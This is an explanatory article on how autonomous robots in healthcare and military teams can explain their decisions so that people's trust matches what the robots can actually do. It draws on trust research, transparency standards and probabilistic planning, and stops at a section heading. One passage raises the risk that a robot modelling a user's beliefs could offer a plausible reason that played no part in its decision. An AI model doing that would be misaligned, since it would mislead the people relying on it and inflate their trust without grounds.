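# Explaining autonomous robots' decisions so that people can trust them correctly in healthcare and military work

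## Why a robot's decisions need explaining

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions towards a goal without a person choosing each one. Its teammates are the people who share its task and depend on what it does. An explanation is a statement or display that gives teammates the reasons for a particular decision the robot made. Much of the vocabulary in research on these explanations comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and from management research on why colleagues trust one another.

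In a hypothetical case, a supply robot is carrying blood to a field aid post and a medic is following it on foot. Her unit has agreed on a route along a farm track, but halfway there the robot turns off into a wood without sending a message. The medic has a few seconds to decide whether to follow it, stop it or take over the controls. The robot's sensors may have detected a fallen tree across the track, or its software may have misclassified a shadow as a tree, and she can't tell which by watching it turn.

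### Trust, reliance and delegation

Trust, in the medic's case, is her willingness to depend on the robot when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of depending on it. The most cited definitions differ on whether trust is an attitude or a willingness. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) combines the two definitions. A person judges how trustworthy the machine is, weighs that judgment against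 the risk of doing without the machine, and is then willing to depend on it or not.

Being willing to rely on a robot does not fully determine whether a person does so. Lee and See list other factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, including workload, the effort of engaging the system, lack of time and the person's confidence in their own skill. A medic who trusts the robot may still stop it because her orders are to keep it in sight. Another may doubt the robot but follow it because she cannot steer it through a wood herself.

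Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds what the robot's reliability warrants, and undertrust falls short of it. Lee and See connect overtrust with misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They connect undertrust, which they call distrust, with disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

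A person's trust can be right on average and still be of little use, so Lee and See add two further measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who trusts a very good robot and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. In *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, Sanneman and Shah (2020) give the example of a semi-autonomous vehicle trained on plenty of highway data but little city data. A single level of trust would be too low for the highway or too high for the city. They recommend that robots support both local trust, which is tied to the situation, and an overall level of trust that a person can apply in new situations.

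The medic's unit has also delegated to the robot, which means handing a task or decision to another member of the team. Delegation can range from a single order to a bare goal such as "get the blood there". How much a person can delegate depends on the robot's level of autonomy. Lee and See use Raja Parasuraman and colleagues' division of automation into four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. The level of autonomy can be understood as how much of this sequence the machine completes before a person has a say. A robot that only reports the fallen tree has a low level of autonomy. One that proposes a detour and waits for approval has a higher level, and the medic's robot, which picks the detour and drives it, is near the highest.

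A system's position on that scale affects what people can learn about it. An operator can compare an information-gathering system's output with the raw data without relying on the system. But when a system carries out actions, Lee and See point out, the operator can see how well it performs only by letting it act. If the medic takes the controls, she will never find out whether the robot would have made it through the wood. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust does not fully recover after a machine becomes more reliable.

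### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than two decades of work on why one person trusts another and reduced the reasons to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence in a particular domain, so an excellent analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusting person believes the other wants to do them good, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is the perception that the other keeps to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, and a lack of any one can undermine trust.

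They say predictability is not enough. A manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so staff keep it to themselves. The same is true of a robot that always takes the shortest path, whatever is on it.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about parties that people perceive as acting with a will of their own, but a supply robot has no goodwill toward the medic. Lee and See adapt the grounds for trust to machines. They replace ability with performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. They replace integrity with process, meaning whether its algorithms suit the situation, and benevolence with purpose, meaning whether people are using the machine for what its designers intended. For the medic, performance is the robot's record of past deliveries, and process is how it weighs a blocked track against rough ground. Purpose includes whether its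 designers built it to protect the cargo or to save time, since a robot built to save time might well take a route through a wood that is rough enough to damage the blood.

Most people know a robot only by its performance, and trust that has a single basis tends to be volatile. Drawing on studies of trust between people, Lee and See report that trust is less fragile when it is based on understanding the other party's motives than when it is based on a record of reliable performance. Explaining a particular decision can provide some of the understanding that a performance record lacks, by showing how the robot reached the decision and sometimes for what purpose.

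A robot that doesn't explain its decisions can lose people's trust even when those decisions are right. Lee and See cite evidence that automation that behaves differently from what operators expect can undermine their trust even when it performs well. They also report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and that people will keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This evidence suggests that trust suffers largely because people are surprised, as they would be if a robot took a detour without telling them.

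### Why changing conditions raise the need

In a stable setting, a briefing can tell the medic most of what she needs to know about the robot. If it ran along one corridor all day, she could learn its habits in a week. In the field, the robot replans whenever new evidence comes in, and each new plan puts her briefing further out of date. Her understanding of what it is doing was correct at the last fork but is wrong now, even though she made no mistake.

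A robot usually bases its new plan on partial evidence. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of how machines can affect a user's trust, uses the example of an uncrewed ground vehicle trying to leave a road network while a pursuer hunts it. Sensors along the roads detect the pursuer only occasionally, and its course is unknown. A human operator monitors the vehicle, can approve or reject its plan, and can make it more aggressive or more conservative, but doesn't know in detail how it decides. The operator needs some indication of the vehicle's chances, given what the sensors have detected so far. A general statement about the vehicle's quality would not help much in choosing between two roads.

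*Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) describes a reconnaissance mission in which a soldier counts objects in hostile terrain while a robot scans for threats. This arrangement is sensible because each covers what the other does not, but it also means the soldier cannot check the robot's warnings against his own observations. He learns what the robot has detected only if it reports it.

Seeing how a robot's decision turns out is a poor substitute for knowing the reasons for it. Wisniewski and colleagues represent a machine's trustworthiness as a probability distribution over possible outcomes, and a single result is one draw from that distribution. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sound choice of detour gets the blood through 80 times in 100 and a careless choice 60 times in 100, and that the medic initially considers the two equally likely. If the blood arrives, the probability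 that the choice was sound rises from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent (0.8 divided by 1.4). If it does not arrive, the probability falls to about 33 per cent (0.2 divided by 0.6). Neither result comes close to establishing whether the choice was sound. Lee and See make the related point that relying on imperfect automation can be the right policy even though some outcomes will be bad. People do not naturally judge this way, because a system's worst behaviour tends to affect their trust in it most.

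People are also slow to adjust trust that they build from outcomes. Lee and See describe earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, which used a first-order differential equation to model how operators' trust in automatic controllers changed after a fault. The largest effect was immediate, and the rest followed an exponential curve whose time constant measures how quickly trust catches up with a change in the machine. The equation accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in the operators' overall patterns of reliance. These figures do not carry over to mobile robots, because the work studied process controllers, but the lag probably does. A robot's competence can change between one bend in the track and the next, so an operator's trust will often reflect how well the robot handled the previous bend.

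### Explanation, transparency and reliability

Transparency is broader than explanation. It is the extent to which a person can see the robot's state, reasons, plans and limits, by any means. A tablet that shows the medic the robot's position and its new path through the wood makes the robot more transparent but does not explain why the path changed. The message "track blocked by fallen tree 40 metres ahead" does explain the change, and the medic can check it by walking forward and looking.

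A robot's reliability is independent of its ability to explain its decisions. A robot can reach the aid post 99 times in 100 without ever giving a reason, and an unreliable robot can give fluent reasons for its wrong turns. Sanneman and Shah treat explanation as a task with its own success rate. A robot may classify objects very well and report its accuracy correctly, yet do badly at identifying the factors behind a particular classification. Lee and See similarly distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, which people can understand well enough to rely on at the right times. The two can conflict, since the best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to follow. Lee and See leave open whether a simpler and less capable system might then be preferable.

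### The case for testing instead

Many people who have considered whether medical AI must be explainable conclude that good testing makes explanation unnecessary. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time. Most of this debate concerns software that advises clinicians, but the argument applies readily to robots.

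One argument against requiring robots to explain their decisions is that medicine already accepts treatments without a full explanation if trials show that they help. Doctors prescribe acetaminophen, metformin and many antidepressants although how these drugs work is partly or wholly unclear, and surgeons perform gastric bypass operations without fully knowing why they succeed. Requiring explanations may also do harm if the explainable system is less accurate and misses more diagnoses. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems but acknowledges that critics have called the preference for them a potential "lethal prejudice". On this view, a medic needs to know how often the robot succeeds and very little else.

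The usual reply is that a drug's trial results are more likely than a machine's to hold in new settings. A paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a model that outperformed expert ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during training. In a hospital in Thailand, the unchanged model could not grade many images because the lighting was poor.

Blackman and Veerapen are not persuaded that this shows a need for explanation. They argue that such failures reflect the quality of the algorithm and its training data, and that open development practices would reveal them. In their view, a clinician can compare a patient with the population in the data without an explanation of the individual output. They add that a wrong answer can come with an explanation that sounds rational.

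Both points are sound, and the warning in the second always applies. The first depends on the person being able to make the comparison. A clinician at a desk can look up a patient's age and the make-up of a data set, but the medic has no access to the fact that matters, which is what the robot's sensors registered at the fork. She might know from testing that the robot drives well in woods by daylight, but tests cover the conditions that the testers foresaw, and she has to judge the one in front of her. An accurate machine also does not guarantee that the team using it will be accurate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of an opaque system and the accuracy of clinicians who use it.

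Blackman and Veerapen distinguish tools that inform a clinician from systems that decide alone. They find the arguments against opaque systems compelling for those that decide alone, but do not extend that verdict to every unexplainable tool. A robot that chooses and acts is a system of the kind that decides alone. The case for requiring an explanation is weak for a robot on a fixed route in a building where its makers have tested it thoroughly. It grows stronger as the robot moves away from tested conditions and as its teammate becomes less able to notice that it has. An explanation does not help someone who has no time to take it in, and Lee and See accept that automation should have the final authority over some time-critical decisions.

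### Accurate trust as the aim

Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust," though developers often give higher trust as the reason for making robots explain themselves. Sanneman and Shah apply this advice to explainable robots, with the goal of matching a user's trust to the system's true capabilities. Kox writes that people in military operations and healthcare must know when the machine is the safer choice and when the human is. She adds that this match will never be perfect, because people cannot measure trustworthiness precisely and a machine's trustworthiness changes with its circumstances.

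Wisniewski and colleagues give evaluators a way to score whether people trust a machine correctly. They compare what a person did with what the person should have done, given the actual prospects with and without the machine. This gives two kinds of correct decision, appropriate trust and appropriate distrust, and two kinds of error. They also show that a person can judge the machine accurately and still decide wrongly by misjudging the prospects without it. For example, a medic may rightly doubt a robot but follow it anyway because she underrates her own ability to steer.

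By this standard, an explanation that leads her to stop the robot when its software has misclassified a shadow as a tree is as good as one that leads her to follow it around a real tree. An evaluator who asked only how much she trusted the robot afterwards would count the stop as a failure.

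## Working out what the human teammate needs to know

When the supply robot leaves the farm track for the wood, the medic can follow it, wait, override it, give the delivery to someone else, or report the change to her unit. A designer can work out what the robot should tell her by starting from these options and finding the facts each one depends on, rather than starting from whatever data the robot holds.

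### From decisions to information

The decision to follow depends on whether the obstacle is real and whether a person can get through the wood on foot. Waiting makes sense only if the track is likely to clear before the blood spoils. The decision to reassign the delivery depends on whether the robot can still finish in time and who else is free. The decision to report the change depends on whether it affects anyone else, usually by altering the arrival time.

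Overriding the robot is harder, because the medic has to be right both that the robot is wrong and about what it should do instead. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), sets out the possible results when a person accepts or overrides a machine. In one of them, the machine is wrong and the person overrides it, but the person's correction is wrong too. A message that only warned the medic that the robot might be mistaken would not help her avoid this error. She also needs to know what the robot has found out about the alternatives, for example that the ground beside the fallen tree is too soft to drive on.

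The designer then cuts the list. The medic already knows her orders and how long the blood will keep, so the robot need not mention either. For each remaining fact, the designer can ask whether a different value would change what she does. If the robot can reach the aid post with its battery at either 80 or 60 per cent, her choice is the same, so the message leaves out the charge unless a detour might drain the battery. The final message might be "Track blocked by fallen tree 40 metres ahead; path through wood adds four minutes; far side of wood not yet scanned."

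The list also depends on how the team has divided the work. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, argues that a machine teammate's autonomy and the way the teammates depend on each other determine what people need to know about it. He begins with a firefighting robot that the Limburg-Noord Fire Brigade in the Netherlands first deployed in May 2025, at a large shop fire, where firefighters steered it remotely. He suggests that firefighters might rely on a more autonomous successor to put out fires and bring out victims where the building is too dangerous for people, but still decide themselves which victims to rescue.

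Firefighters must be able to observe, predict and direct different things in each of these arrangements. While the robot works alone behind a wall, they would need to know its position and next move. When choosing whom to rescue, they would need to know what its sensors have detected about each victim.

Verhagen also distinguishes dependence that a task requires from dependence that is only useful. If the medic's robot cannot open a gate, it has to tell her before it gets there. If it can open the gate but she could do it faster, telling her is optional, and the robot can skip the message when she is busy.

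### What the robot is doing, why, and what it expects

The best-known checklist for this information is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in the 2014 report. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a changing environment. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues applied the same three levels to what a person needs to know about a machine.

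At level 1 the robot shows its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. The medic sees that it is heading through the wood to the aid post. At level 2 it shows the reasoning behind the action, including the constraints it considered. The medic sees that a tree blocks the track and that the robot accepts rough ground to avoid a long delay. At level 3 it shows the consequences it predicts, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions. The medic sees the new arrival time and a warning that the robot has not scanned the far side.

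In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and a person may not need all of them. Someone with little time may decide well enough from the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasoning. Which levels to include therefore depends on the decisions on the medic's list.

Explaining the machine's reasoning matters most when the person has information that the machine lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 paper that restates the model, describes a planner that reports the three constraints behind its plan. The operator has read intelligence reports that the planner lacks, and tells it to ignore one of the constraints. Without seeing the constraints, the operator might never have noticed that the plan was worse than it needed to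 be.

The same paper describes an experiment that Selkowitz and colleagues published in 2017 with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats and kept track of the robot through a display. Each person used four versions of the display: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels, and all three plus uncertainty. People understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better with all three levels than with the first two. The effect on understanding was modest, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variance. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit.

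The task may partly explain that last result. People who only have to keep track of a robot have less need to know how uncertain it is than someone who must choose whether to follow it, and the 2018 paper cites other studies in which showing uncertainty improved the team's performance. The wider evidence is also mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, covers 17 studies, nine of which measured situation awareness. Some of those nine reported an improvement and others no effect.

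Participants in the squad-robot experiment also trusted the robot most when they saw all three levels, but this does not show that their trust was accurate. In 2014, Chen and colleagues had cautioned that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since people who can see clearly that a machine is unreliable should trust it less.

The transparency model draws on Lee and See's three grounds for trusting a machine, which are its purpose, process and performance. Sanneman and Shah illustrate these with statements that a factory robot might make. It can lift parts of up to 10 kilograms but cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace (purpose). It chooses what to move from schedules that people have programmed (process). It places 90 per cent of items correctly (performance). These statements hold before and after any particular decision, so they belong in a briefing, whereas the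 levels of the transparency model describe the current decision.

A goal roughly corresponds to purpose, and reasoning to process. A forecast matches performance less closely, because performance is a record of past success. The medic can use both the record and the forecast. If the robot has usually arrived later than it estimated, she should discount its new estimate.

The factory robot's blind spot also shows why live messages cannot replace the briefing. A robot that cannot sense people in its workspace cannot warn them when they step in, so they have to learn about limits of this kind beforehand.

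### The questions people ask

Level 2 of the model requires reasons, but any decision has many reasons and a teammate wants only a few. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy and the social sciences, offers a way to select them. Miller found that people usually ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative.

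When the medic asks "Why did it turn?", she could mean "Why did it take the wood instead of the track?", and the answer is the fallen tree. She could also mean "Why did it turn without asking me?" Then she would need to hear that the robot had lost its radio link, or that its settings allow detours of up to five minutes without approval. To answer either question, the robot's planner has to compare the robot's choice with the alternative she has in mind. Identifying that alternative is often easier in a team than elsewhere, because she expected the robot to follow the agreed plan.

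In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected questions about household robots from 100 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each person watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding clothes or cooking shrimp, and read two written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, they wrote two questions about it and two more that such a robot should be able to answer, and rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped 144 entries, most of them commands phrased as questions, and sorted the remaining 1,893 into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

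Only 28 per cent of the why-questions named an alternative, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?" This is consistent with Miller's claim, which also covers unspoken alternatives, but it means that a robot will often have to infer the alternative the person has in mind. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that it could do so from the other fruit on the table.

Only 9.8 per cent of the questions began with "why", which is the larger surprise for research on explanation. The most common questions (21.4 per cent) were about details of what the robot had done, such as which ingredients it had put in a salad. Questions about its abilities came next (12.6 per cent), then requests for its assessment of how the task had gone (10.7 per cent).

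People rated questions about possible problems as the most important, with an average of 4.01. These included what the robot would do if it dropped something and how it made sure it was right. Why-questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest score. The gap is less than half a point and no category averaged below 3.5, so this doesn't mean that reasons are unimportant. But it suggests that a robot that can explain only its last action will leave out much of what people want to know, including what it would do if something went wrong next.

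The figures transfer poorly to a military field unit or a hospital ward. The videos lasted 35 seconds on average, the participants were onlookers with nothing at stake, and only four of them had ever programmed a robot. Asking them for two questions that went beyond the scene may have encouraged questions about the robot's abilities. Each person saw each robot do a task only once. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that people who work with the same robot repeatedly may stop asking what it can do and start asking why it has behaved differently than usual.

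Participants' questions differed with their experience of robots, which hints at what expert teams might ask. The 76 people with little experience used 23.3 per cent of their questions to ask for details of what the robot had done, compared with 15.7 per cent for the 24 with more experience, who asked more about potential problems and how the robot decided. The more experienced group was too small to establish what a trauma team would ask, and it watched only household videos. A hospital or military unit could repeat the method with its own staff and robot, and record which decision the answer to each question would affect.

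### What the listener already believes

A robot needs some estimate of what its teammate knows before it can leave that information out. If the medic saw the fallen tree before the robot did, telling her about it would waste a few seconds of her time. But if she wrongly believes that a stream cuts across the wood, it would be useful to tell her that the path is dry, which someone without that belief would not need to hear.

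In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Some roboticists try to give robots a working version of it, so that a robot can estimate what a person believes and adapt its behaviour or explanations to fit. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people found robots that reasoned about human beliefs more helpful, and another in which people found them more trustworthy. But it also cites evidence that a robot's explanations can fail to improve understanding or decisions, and a 2024 study which concluded that the language models of the time were not reliable at theory-of-mind reasoning.

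They propose treating belief modelling as a form of explanation and holding it to the same standards. They take seven criteria from an existing framework for evaluating explainable AI, including whether an explanation is brief, plausible to people, and faithful to the process that produced the decision. They then checked eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction, published between 2020 and 2025. All eight had assessed brevity and plausibility, but none had examined whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning.

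Some of the scoring is crude. Bauer and colleagues counted any study with at least 100 participants as having tested whether explanations stay stable under small changes in the input, but the number of participants is poor evidence of stability. The finding on faithfulness is more reliable because it covers only whether a study examined the robot's reasoning at all. It also shows a danger in the approach, which is that a robot with a good model of the medic's beliefs could select the reason she would find easiest to accept. If that reason played no part in the decision, her trust would rise without good reason.

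When a team shares a plan, the robot can get the same information more simply by keeping a list of what the plan assumed, which messages it has sent, and which ones the medic has acknowledged. The list will not reveal a mistaken belief about a stream, but it will prevent most repetition, and a designer can check it line by line.

### Different roles, different needs

The medic is rarely the only person who has to make a decision about the robot. The engineering body IEEE starts from this premise in its transparency standard, *IEEE Standard 7001-2021*, published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The standard applies to autonomous systems in general, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists care robots and medical diagnosis systems among its examples.

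*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of the standard, which divides the people who need transparency into users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, and each level is a requirement that a system either meets or does not. The outline below gives the draft's levels for robots for two of the groups.

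| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a plain manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's previous action on request | A log in a standard format that also holds high-level decisions |
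| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes all the levels below it, but a designer can offer users some levels without others. Level 4 for users closely matches the questions that Wachowiak's participants rated most important.

In a worked example in the draft, a fictional company wants to sell a cleaning robot to hospitals and care homes. It chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and leaves out the function that explains previous actions, because the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. The company could not make the same argument for a robot that replans its route around hazards. Investigators get a log of the robot's decisions without the reasons for them. The company has to write down why it stopped at each level, so a buyer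 can dispute its reasons.

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot that comes with an adequate manual could qualify. Winfield, Booth and colleagues acknowledge that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading. Buyers should therefore ask suppliers which level the robot reaches for each group.

The five groups have no separate category for clinicians or commanders, who matter in hospitals and military operations. Both would presumably count as users, but the draft describes users as non-experts who deal with the robot directly. A commander may never see the robot and may have other casualties to move. In Wachowiak and colleagues' data, 36 per cent of questions from people who read a written report were about details of what the robot had done, against 16 per cent from those who watched the robot on video. A commander who relies on reports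 is probably in a similar position to those readers, and needs the basic facts before any reasons.

A patient may be a user or a bystander, depending on whether they give the robot instructions. For users of a care robot, the draft stresses that the robot should be predictable and never frightening, and suggests that it might answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" For bystanders, the first requirement is that people are unlikely to mistake the robot for anything but a machine, and that it identifies itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the robot records.

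An accident investigator arrives after the event and depends on what the robot stored. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) sets out what it should record, including the robot's high-level decisions, the commands sent to its motors, and its joint positions, from which an investigator can reconstruct its posture. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for these recorders in robots that interact with people.

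That draft specifies three types of record. One identifies the robot, its maker and the person responsible for it, and another summarises what the recorder holds. The third type consists of time-stamped entries on the robot's operation, with fields for motor commands and actual positions, battery level, sensor readings, camera images, sound, text commands, and a decision code with its reason. Nearly all of these fields are optional, including the one for decisions. A recorder could therefore comply with the draft but give an investigator only a full account of the robot's movements, without the reasons for them. Anyone who specifies a recorder based on this draft should make the decision field compulsory.

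The robot's storage is limited, and when it is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The record of an event has to last until someone retrieves the robot, which in a military operation might take days.

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot interfere with the robot's operation. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues also suggest that the robot could use the record to answer users who ask why it just did something. They note that this would break the one-way rule, since the robot's controller would have to read from the recorder. The robot could avoid this conflict by writing each decision to two places and answering teammates from the copy outside the recorder.

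### One turn, four people

In another hypothetical case, a robot is carrying a wounded soldier to an aid post while a medic walks beside it. The planned route crosses a ditch. The robot measures the bank at 24 degrees, above its 20-degree limit for carrying a casualty, and turns left along a wall.

| Role | Decision | Sentence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medic beside the robot | Follow it, or stop it and carry the stretcher across the ditch by hand | "Turning left because the ditch bank is too steep to keep the stretcher level; the wall track adds six minutes, and its last 200 metres are unscanned." |
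| Commander | Keep to the plan, or send a vehicle to meet the robot | "Casualty 2 now due at the aid post at 14:26 instead of 14:20, or about 14:40 if the wall track is blocked." |
| Casualty | Lie still, or call out to the medic | "This robot is taking you to the aid post and is turning left to keep the stretcher level; the medic is beside you." |
| Accident investigator | Trace the turn to the scanner, the slope limit or a person's order | "14:08:31: bank slope 24°, limit with casualty 20°; crossing rejected, wall track selected; no operator command received." |

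The medic's sentence covers all three levels of the transparency model and explains the choice between the wall track and the agreed route, which she is likely to wonder about. The commander's sentence leaves out the ditch because the cause of the delay would not affect the decision to send a vehicle. If the delay were only one minute, the robot would not need to tell the commander about it. A surgeon at the aid post would need the same arrival time, but with the casualty's condition instead of the state of the track, to decide when to have a team ready and what to prepare.

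The sentence for the casualty contains no probabilities because a wounded person on a stretcher can do little with the information that 200 metres of the route are unscanned. The robot must still not claim that the route is safe when it does not know. If the casualty asks, the medic can answer.

All four sentences should come from the same stored record. If the medic heard that the bank was too steep, but the log shows that the scanner returned no reading at the ditch, the explanation she heard was false, even if it sounded sensible.

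## Producing an explanation from the robot's decision process

A faithful explanation states the reasons that produced the decision, rather than a plausible story told afterwards. The medic cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful. Its faithfulness depends on how the software produced it, which depends on how the robot decides. A robot that plans with explicit probabilities and penalties stores its reasons in a form that a program can read. A neural network that turns camera images into movements has no such record, so engineers have to approximate its reasons, have a language model describe its behaviour, or train it to write out reasoning before it acts.

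### Robots that plan under uncertainty

Many robots that act on unreliable sensor readings use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a task in which the robot cannot observe everything that matters. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the robot's action.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote templates that turn each part of such a model into a sentence. Their simulated robot scouts eight buildings in a foreign town, and a human teammate then searches each one. Before entering a building, the teammate chooses whether to put on protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds. A teammate who meets danger without gear dies, and the team has to search the whole town again.

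| Part of the model | What it holds for the scouting robot | Example of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | Facts about the world, some of them hidden, such as whether gunmen are in a building | "I am 67% confident about this assessment" |
| Actions (A) | Moving to a building, or declaring it safe or dangerous | "I think the doctor's office is safe" |
| Transitions (P) | The probability of each result of an action | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured", if the teammate enters without gear |
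| Observations (Ω) | The readings that the sensors can return | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals" (NBC stands for nuclear, biological and chemical) |
| Sensor model (O) | The probability of each reading in each state | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time" |
| Rewards (R) | The value of finishing the search and keeping the teammate healthy, minus the cost of time | "The protective gear will slow you down a little" |

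Because some of the state is hidden, the robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After each reading, it multiplies the probability of every state by the chance of getting that reading in that state, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. To choose an action, it simulates a limited number of steps ahead, averages the reward of each action over its belief, and takes the action with the highest average.

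The program fills the templates with numbers from the same model. For the injury sentence, it computes the sum over all states *s* of b(*s*) × Pr(injury | *s*, no gear), where b(*s*) is the probability the robot assigns to state *s*. The templates can be reused for any POMDP, but someone has to write the wording for each observation and goal in a new task. The reward template loses some information because the program computes the expected reward for each goal separately but chooses the wording only by whether that reward is positive or negative. A delay of 30 seconds and one of ten minutes would therefore produce the same sentence.

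### One recommendation, four explanations

An example with invented figures shows what each kind of sentence is useful for. Before the robot scans a building, the probability of danger is 20 per cent. Its camera detects danger in 70 per cent of dangerous buildings and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe ones. The corresponding figures for its microphone are 60 and 5 per cent. The two sensors' errors are independent given whether the building is dangerous.

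In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such buildings, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The camera detects nothing in 60 of the dangerous ones and 720 of the safe ones, so if it detects nothing, the probability of danger falls to 60 out of 780, or 7.7 per cent. The microphone would pick up hostile talk in 36 of those 60 dangerous buildings and 36 of those 720 safe ones. If it does, the probability rises to 36 out of 72, or 50 per cent.

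The delay from wearing gear has a penalty of 1 unit, and an injury without gear has a penalty of 20. Gear is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 5 per cent, because 20 times that probability is then more than 1. At 50 per cent, going in without gear has an average penalty of 10 units, so the robot recommends gear.

The confidence explanation is "The probability of danger is 50 per cent." It lets the teammate compare the robot's estimate with her own information and decide whether to ask for another scan. But she might read 50 per cent as a coin toss and ignore the advice, even though the average penalty for going without gear is ten times that for wearing it. The figure describes the danger in the building, not how clear-cut the recommendation is. In a footnote to *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill acknowledge that probability and confidence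 are generally different concepts and that they used one to approximate the other.

The observation explanation is "The camera detected no gunmen; the microphone picked up hostile talk." She can check each reading against what she knows. If she recognises the voices as a radio play, she can discount the microphone. The probability then returns to 7.7 per cent. That is above the 5 per cent threshold, so she should still wear the gear, but she could not learn this from the message.

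The sensor-limit explanation is "The camera misses 30 per cent of dangers; the microphone gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe buildings." From this she can see why an image showing no danger did not prove the building safe. She can also correct for conditions that the robot has not detected. If she sees dust on the lens, she can disregard the camera's reading, and the probability of danger becomes 75 per cent. The most important error rate for the robot to report is the miss rate when a sensor found nothing and the false-alarm rate when it raised an alarm.

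The cost explanation is "Gear costs 1 unit of delay; going in without it costs 10 on average." She can use it to replace the robot's priorities with her own. If someone inside is bleeding and the delay would cost more than 10 units, she should go in without gear. It is also the only one of the four messages that shows the decision was not close.

When the robot has time to give only one reason, the program can find the most useful one by changing each reading and recalculating. If the microphone had picked up nothing, the probability of danger would have been 3.4 per cent and the robot would have recommended going in without gear. If the camera had also detected danger, the probability would have been 95 per cent and the recommendation would have stayed the same. The robot should therefore mention the microphone, because changing that reading changes the recommendation.

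These explanations accurately describe the robot's model, but the model may be wrong about the building. For example, if one fault can affect both sensors, their errors are not independent, and the robot will report the wrong number its model produces. Wang and colleagues built this kind of weakness into their testbed, where a robot can overestimate or underestimate the accuracy of its sensors. In their online experiment, explanations improved trust and team performance overall.

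### Comparing the plan with an alternative

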